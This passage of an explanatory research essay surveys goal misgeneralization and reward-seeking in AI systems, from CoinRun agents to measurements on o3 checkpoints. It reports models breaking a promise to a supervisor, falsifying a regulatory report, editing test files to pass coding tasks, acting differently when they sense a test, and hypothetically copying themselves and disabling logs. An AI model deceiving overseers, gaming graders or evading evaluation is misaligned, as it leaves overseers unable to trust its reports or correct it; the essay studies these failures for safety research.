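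The failure rate in a test can also differ from the failure rate in use, which depends on how common distinguishing levels are. If an agent misses 45 percent of the coins in distinguishing levels, and such levels make up 1 in 1,000 after deployment, its goal will make it fail in about 1 level in 2,200. If almost every level is a distinguishing level, it will fail in nearly half of them. The test shows which goal the agent has, but the designer needs a separate estimate of how often that goal will cause failures.

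### Getting rival goals from unlabeled levels

The hardest part is thinking of the rival goal, so a program that suggests one would help. Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that does this for CoinRun, using a method they call concept extrapolation. The method takes a concept that fits the training data, such as "the situation that earns reward," and works out the different ways it could extend to new situations.

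The agent first trains on ordinary levels and records which situations earned reward. Each record contains the last two images and the action taken. The agent then explores 50 levels with the coin in new places, where it receives no reward. It moves mainly to the right and saves what it sees in the first 50 steps of each level.

A proprietary algorithm called ACE compares the new pictures with the old records and produces two candidate reward functions. One matched "get to the right-hand end," and the other matched "get the coin."

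Armstrong and colleagues don't explain how ACE works, except to say that it can use unlabeled data and "diversification." They describe earlier methods of that kind, which train several predictors to fit the labeled data and penalize them for relying on the same features or making related predictions on unlabeled data. In CoinRun, such a method would look for two predictors that agree when the coin is at the end of the level and disagree when it is elsewhere.

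The agent can then show a person one typical picture for each candidate and ask which is right. The answer is a single bit. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. Afterward it collected the coin in 71.70 percent of 50,000 test levels, against 59.13 percent for the standard agent. A "prudent" version that pursued the average of the two candidates without asking collected it in 65.42 percent. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall, the agent that had asked went back for the coin.

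This is progress on the problem of naming the rival goal, since the person only had to recognize the right goal when they saw it. But somebody still had to supply levels in which the coin had moved. If all 50 new levels had kept the coin at the end, the two candidates would have agreed on all of them, and there would have been nothing to ask the person about. The experiment also needed only two candidates, in a game whose rival goal was already known. It is not clear how many candidates a richer environment would produce, or whether the right one would be among them.

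### Agents that ask for help

Another approach is to leave the agent's goal alone and have it call a supervisor when something looks unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests this in CoinRun. The researchers trained one agent on ordinary levels and another on levels with randomly placed coins. The second agent acted as the supervisor, choosing the first agent's next action whenever it asked for help. The researchers compared methods for deciding when to ask by how often the agent got the coin for a given amount of help, over 1,000 levels.

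In the simplest methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure what to do, for example when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. The experimenters set the thresholds from the agent's usual confidence in ordinary levels. All five versions did about equally well, and better than an agent with no help.

However, the agent mostly asked at the wrong time. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of a level, and usually asked only once it had reached the wall on the far right, with the coin already behind it. This makes sense if the agent is pursuing the end of the level. Running right is still the obvious move when the coin is in an odd place, so the agent can be quite sure of what to do next even though it has the wrong goal.

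Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector that learns what training observations look like and flags anything too different from them. It did barely better than the confidence methods on raw pictures, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the picture.

Neither version beat the much simpler rule of asking for help at random, though. Random asking did significantly better than the confidence methods and about as well as the detector that used the internal representation. Random requests come throughout the level, so the supervisor could steer the agent toward the coin before the agent ran past it.

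To find out how much better an agent could do, the experimenters trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. This wouldn't be possible in practice, because the unfamiliar situations wouldn't be available in advance. Both programs did far better than every other method. One received the raw picture, and it asked 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was in view and never when there was none. The other received only the agent's internal representation, and it asked more often without a coin in view (13.4 percent) than with one (6.1 percent). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

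Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin. If so, no method that relies on this representation could detect that a coin is out of place. The evidence is indirect, since a program may ignore information that the representation contains, and *Understanding RL Vision* found features for coins in another CoinRun network. But Trinh and colleagues' result fits with the finding that the critic gave the same estimates with and without a coin in view.

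In a larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) evaluated 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control and when to take it back. They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell far short of the best possible policy.

Danesh and colleagues choose a method in advance by simulating the unfamiliar situations, which the designer doesn't have yet. The trained agent plays the expert, and a weaker copy trained on only a few tasks plays the agent in need of help. The copy fails mainly because it lacks skill. The CoinRun agent has plenty of skill but the wrong goal, so a method that does well in the simulation may still miss the moment when the agent runs past the coin.

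In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can learn to do well even where some mistakes are permanent, if it can ask a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. Both the number of questions and the total loss grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the questions grew like the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million.

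The outcome then depends on what counts as similar. An agent that treats a level with a coin in the middle as just another level would apply what it had learned without asking.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates uncertainty about the user's goal from uncertainty about the world in agents built on language models. The system generates several interpretations of the user's goal and compares the actions each would require. If the uncertainty comes from the goal, it asks the user. If the uncertainty would remain even with the goal clear, it looks for evidence about the world. Otherwise it acts. This gets closer to the right question, because a CoinRun agent facing a misplaced coin needs to know what its designers wanted, not how the level works. But the system can ask about a difference between two interpretations only if it has generated both.

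## Proxies that agree with the reward on every training input

Moving the coin helps in CoinRun because it creates levels in which running right earns less than fetching the coin. For some proxies, no training input can create such a difference in reward. When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, its reward is the score that a grader gives its answers. The grader can be a set of automatic tests, a person or another model. If the model has learned to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, and it predicts the grader correctly, it will get the highest score on any task that designers add to its training.

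*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines one such proxy, reward-seeking, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. High scores alone don't make a model a reward-seeker, because a model that has learned to write good code may earn full reward without representing a grader.

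Penalties don't help either. If the designers lower the score of any answer whose written reasoning mentions the grader, a reward-seeking model that predicts the grader well will leave those mentions out. Training can penalize the model for predicting the grader wrongly, but that only makes it better at seeking reward.

Doing what the grader rewards still differs from doing what the designers intend when the grader makes a mistake, when nobody is grading, or when the model is wrong about what the grader rewards. In principle, each case could show which goal a model has, but each has its own obstacle.

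### Graders that make mistakes

Friedl and colleagues study an agent that receives a question about some variable $Y$ and gives an answer $D$. An evaluator forms its best guess $E$ from what it can observe, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if $D=E$ and 0 otherwise.

The designers want honest answers, meaning answers that give the value of $Y$ that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. An honest answer can be false. For example, a football referee who follows linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time is honest even when they get a call wrong. An agent that answers with the evaluator's best guess instead of its own is an evaluation simulator.

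Some of the evaluator's mistakes are random, and others follow a pattern that the agent can learn. Let $x$ be everything the agent observes before it answers. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some $x$ in training,

$$\arg\max_y P(E=y\mid x)\ \neq\ \arg\max_y P(Y=y\mid x).$$

If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, the agent's best guess about what the evaluator will say differs from its best guess about the truth. Theorem 5.1 states that every robustly capable agent, meaning one that acts optimally, is then an evaluation simulator. The proof is that reward depends on matching the evaluator, so the optimal answer is the evaluator's. Where the evaluator is mistaken, a capable enough agent believes something else, because it has an accurate model of the world.

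Suppose an agent checks computer code and earns a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches a human engineer's. If the engineer calls one kind of subtly broken code correct 80 percent of the time, then on such code the answer "correct" earns 0.8 on average and the honest answer earns 0.2. If the engineer instead mislabeled a random 10 percent of all code, the honest answer would earn 0.9 on average. Honesty is therefore still optimal when the mistakes are random, but not when the agent can learn to predict them.

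The word "every" in the theorem is justified only if the agent is exactly optimal. If the subtly broken code makes up one training example in 1,000, an honest agent loses only 0.0006 of its average reward, and real training might never correct that. The theorem also holds only for almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision that affects only its reward, so it doesn't cover an assistant whose answers change what its user does next.

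Designers could respond by training only on questions that the evaluator gets right. Theorem 5.2 covers this case, assuming that the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training and that, as far as the designers know, training may return any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. Under these assumptions, training may return the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals, one that rewards giving the most probable value of $Y$ and one that rewards matching the evaluator. While the evaluator is always right, the same answers are optimal for both goals, so the training environment is ambiguous between them and the proof can use the general lemma about ambiguous environments. The lemma also requires the goals to diverge substantially on at least one distribution. A mistake by the evaluator on one rare question is enough, because the goals diverge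 substantially on the distribution that asks only that question.

The two theorems imply that if designers train on hard questions with a fallible evaluator, simulating the evaluator gets more reward than answering honestly. If they leave the hard questions out, nothing in training distinguishes the two behaviors, even though those are the questions on which people most need honest answers.

A better evaluator would help. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position before anyone had knowingly observed the planet, and Johann Galle could check the inference in 1846 because he had a good telescope. With enough such tools, an evaluator might stop making mistakes on a whole class of questions. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they care about, and their model already makes the optimistic assumption that the evaluator understands the world correctly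 and lacks only information.

### What makes reward-seeking spread

Theorem 5.2 does not give the probability that training will produce an evaluation simulator. Recent work approaches that question by treating training as selection among a model's possible answers.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait goes together with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. In the simplest version, where each round keeps answers in proportion to their reward, the share $T$ of answers that show a trait changes by

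$$\Delta T=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,R)}{\bar R},$$

where $s$ is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, $R$ is the answer's reward and $\bar R$ is the average reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and that these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.5. The covariance between reasoning about the grader and reward is 0.009, and the average reward is 0.51. After one round, the share of answers that involve this reasoning rises by 0.009/0.51, to about 11.8 percent. If the rewards stay the same, the share reaches 41 percent after ten rounds and 81 percent after twenty.

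The experiments used small language models and gave each possible answer a fixed trait that was correlated, to varying degrees, with the quality that earned reward. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with reward and rarer when they correlated negatively, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

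If reward-seeking and doing the intended task get the same reward on every training example, the covariance between reward-seeking and reward is zero, and selection doesn't change the share of reward-seeking answers. So a perfect grader wouldn't make reward-seeking spread in this way, but it wouldn't remove it either. Reward-seeking spreads on tasks where thinking about the grader increases reward, such as tasks with a flawed grader or tasks where it helps to guess what the hidden tests check.

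*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let researchers quantitatively test hypotheses they have mostly argued for in words, such as the one in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

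A toy calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose training lasts 20 rounds, and each round multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 1.2 and the odds of a trick that works only in that round's environment by 1.5. If all 20 rounds use the same environment, the odds of the trick grow by a factor of about 3,300 and those of reward-seeking by about 38. If each round uses a different environment, the odds of each trick grow by only 1.5, while those of reward-seeking still grow by about 38.

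The toy model in *Physics of RL* estimates how much variety it takes for reward-seeking to win. On a log-log plot of the amount of variety against the initial probability of reward-seeking, the boundary beyond which reward-seeking wins is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

### Giving the model false beliefs

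In the remaining case, the model is wrong about what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI create this situation by changing what a model believes about its grader, then check whether its behavior changes to match.

Reading the model's written reasoning is easier and provides some evidence. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two saved copies of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, discussed graders in 30 to 32 percent of their transcripts. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

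The researchers could also have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may not take such a statement at face value. In one of their transcripts, the model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test.

They therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning. For each claim, a language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as articles, memos and training manuals, all set in a world where the claim is true. Further training on these documents leads the model under study to absorb the claim much as it absorbed facts in pretraining. The documents describe only what the grader or some other party prefers. They never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might then simply imitate it.

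The claims mostly concern matters of taste in Python code:

- building a list in one compact expression (a comprehension) or with a loop
- putting text in single or double quotes
- catching errors or letting the program fail

The parties are the grader, users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law, a control that should matter little to a coding model.

### Why the beliefs have to conflict

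A simpler experiment would teach the model only that its grader likes comprehensions and check whether it writes more of them. Højmark and colleagues first tried this kind of design on models trained to please one known party. It failed because each model changed its code by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favored comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must agree, and wrote comprehensions.

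This problem arises even with a model that cares only about users. If the grader rewards comprehensions, the model can reasonably guess that users like them too, and it would then change its code in the same way as a reward-seeker.

The solution is to teach the model two claims that conflict. In one copy of the model, the documents imply that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In a second copy, the preferences are the other way round. Let $p_1$ be the share of programs with comprehensions in the first copy and $p_2$ the share in the second. The measure is the gap in log-odds between the two copies:

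$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model's output favors the grader's preference. Using two copies removes the effect of habit, because a model that writes comprehensions 90 percent of the time regardless of anyone's preference does so in both copies and has a gap of zero. The logarithm matters when a feature is already very common or very rare. A share of 95 percent, for example, has little room to rise.

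To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each model was trained to please every time. In the comparison between the grader and users, for example, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies.

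The user-pleasing model did less well on the other three sets of tasks, where it leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and the training did move it toward users. That is plausible, but the check still worked least well on the most important comparison.

### The checkpoints of o3

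The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

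When the grader was one of the two parties, the gap in its favor tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. If the only cause were that later checkpoints are better at absorbing documents, these gaps should have grown as well.

The trend was strong and nearly steady on short Python problems, but weaker and less certain on realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks that involve a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why the trend varied.

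Because quotation marks are harmless, a further experiment tested a conflict over honesty. One set of documents taught the model that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its coding task.

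| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | about 4.2 |

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a vivid example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's unit tests. It promised never to use the tool but used it.

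The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before any fine-tuning as it did after learning from the documents that the grader rewards finishing. Its behavior changed when it learned instead that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after fine-tuning on either set of documents, perhaps because all of them dwell on honesty and so bring it to mind.

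The 9 percent figure may be the most worrying. This copy of the model believed the leadership wanted the task finished and the grader wanted honesty, and it was honest 91 percent of the time. Someone who tested only this copy would have seen a mostly honest model, but the other copy, which began from the same network, broke its promise in 87 percent of cases.

The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a regulatory report. The late checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the early checkpoint's behavior depended on this only slightly.

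### Models trained to exploit their graders

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task. It differs from reward-seeking because a model could learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without tracking what the grader rewards in general.

Redwood Research supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the files that tested their code. Højmark and colleagues compared both with the original models on short Python tasks, measuring the shift toward the grader's preference between comprehensions and loops. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the shift was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to edit tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

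The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger shift suggests that the models had learned something broader than their trick. Redwood had also noticed, before these measurements could influence it, that the gpt-oss model seemed to adopt reward-seeking faster and more openly than the Kimi model. The measurements rank the models in the same order, but with only two models this is mild evidence for the method.

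vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Its training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked as well on this model.

The method doesn't settle which explanation is right. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect either a lack of reward-seeking or a poor setup. The o3 trend comes from one training run of one model family, so it is too early to assume that every run produces it.

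### What the method takes for granted

Højmark and colleagues run their experiments on fine-tuned copies but draw conclusions about the original models, so they assume that the documents change the targeted beliefs and little else. They did not test this directly by comparing the copies with the originals on a broad range of unrelated tasks.

The method also assumes that the model's own concept of each party matches the one in the documents. This is likely for graders, users and developers, since distinguishing them is useful to a model in training. It is less clear that a Chinese model such as Kimi has a clear concept of "OpenAI's leadership". And if the documents about one party are more convincing than those about another, the model will seem to favor that party. This bias would distort a single measurement more than a comparison between two checkpoints given the same documents.

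Some models recalled the documents when asked directly but did not use them in a task, especially a complex one. That would make reward-seeking look weaker than it is. Most of the tasks were also short and simple, so the results may not carry over to an AI system that spends days on a research project. The researchers also did not include every possible party. A model might follow some other authority, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, more than it follows the grader.

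Finally, the definition leaves out why the model follows the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding further training that would change that goal. Both kinds of model behave alike while someone is grading. When grading stops, the first has nothing left to pursue and the second no longer has a reason to please graders. A more capable model might also notice that someone had implanted its beliefs and hide how it would otherwise act.

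### Models that can recognize a test

If nobody is grading, a reward-seeker has no reason to do what the designers intend. The designers could try to see how it behaves then by giving it work that looks ungraded and watching in secret, but the model may notice signs of the test.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes this difficulty precise. A policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)$ gives the probability of each response $a$ after an interaction $h$, where $\theta$ is a hypothesis about how well aligned the model is. The variable $z$ is any other information available to the model that correlates with being tested, such as a typical style of prompt. A model is evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on $z$, even if $z$ is not conclusive evidence of a test. The definition includes models that behave differently on purpose and models that have overfitted to the look of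 standard tests.

Santos-Grueiro proves that, for evaluation-aware models and finite tests, good behavior shows only that a model belongs to a set of policies that all behave well under the test conditions, not that it is well aligned. The theorem depends on assumptions about how flexible the policies are and what the evaluator can observe.

Suppose one policy always complies, and a second does the same whenever there are signs of a test but does something else otherwise. If every test shows those signs, both policies produce the same test results with the same probabilities. More tests of the same kind therefore do not change the observer's odds between them, as with the coin and the end of the level. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to show that ordinary training can produce behavior that depends on signs of evaluation.

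The two policies tie exactly only if the signs that distinguish tests from ordinary use are completely reliable. If the second policy mistakes 1 percent of tests for ordinary use and always misbehaves when it does, 300 tests have about a 95 percent chance of catching it. If it misbehaves in only one in 1,000 of the tests it mistakes for ordinary use, the same chance requires about 300,000 tests. So it is worth making tests resemble ordinary use as closely as possible, even if designers can never be sure they have removed every sign. The theorem does not cover this practical benefit because it concerns only exact ties.

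Tests have graders too, so a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what they reward will score well on an honesty test for the same reason it scores well in training. Højmark and colleagues similarly conclude that training against a bad response may teach the model only that graders disapprove of it in that setting, without changing the model's tendency to follow graders.

### Situations that nobody can safely stage

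Some situations are too dangerous to create for a test, even if the model could not tell it was being tested. When an experimenter moves the coin, the worst outcome is a level without a reward. But suppose the question is whether a model that runs a company's servers would copy itself elsewhere and switch off the logs if it had the chance. If the chance is real, a model that fails the test does the damage. A simulated chance is safe, but the simulation must differ from the real situation in some way to be harmless, and a capable model that looks closely may notice the difference.

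*Giving AIs Safe Motivations* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, treats this problem as central. Before a model is ever in a position where misbehavior would be catastrophic, developers need to establish that it will behave well there. But they can observe it only in situations where failure would not be catastrophic. The CoinRun designers could move the coin to find out whether good behavior carried over, but developers cannot safely run the equivalent test.

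Some dangerous situations are also new. No one has seen a world in which millions of copies of one model do most of the work of governments and companies, so a designer who wanted to simulate it would have to guess which features matter. A simulation that left out an important one would be like a set of CoinRun levels that vary everything except the coin's position.

Tests in situations that are more familiar and easier to test are still useful. According to Santos-Grueiro, they can uncover specific failures, show how well a model withstands known kinds of pressure, and bound how often it misbehaves under the tested conditions. Passing them is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model. Stronger assurance would require information beyond the model's inputs and outputs, such as evidence from inside the network.

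A failed test is much easier to interpret than a passed one. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in 87 percent of cases, which shows that it could not be trusted to keep one, whatever its goals were. Højmark and colleagues also suggest repeating their measurement throughout a training run. A sudden rise in the gap between grader and developers could be an early sign that the grader has begun to reward something the model itself treats as unintended, while the behavior is still rare enough to miss. They have not yet tested whether the sign would appear in time.
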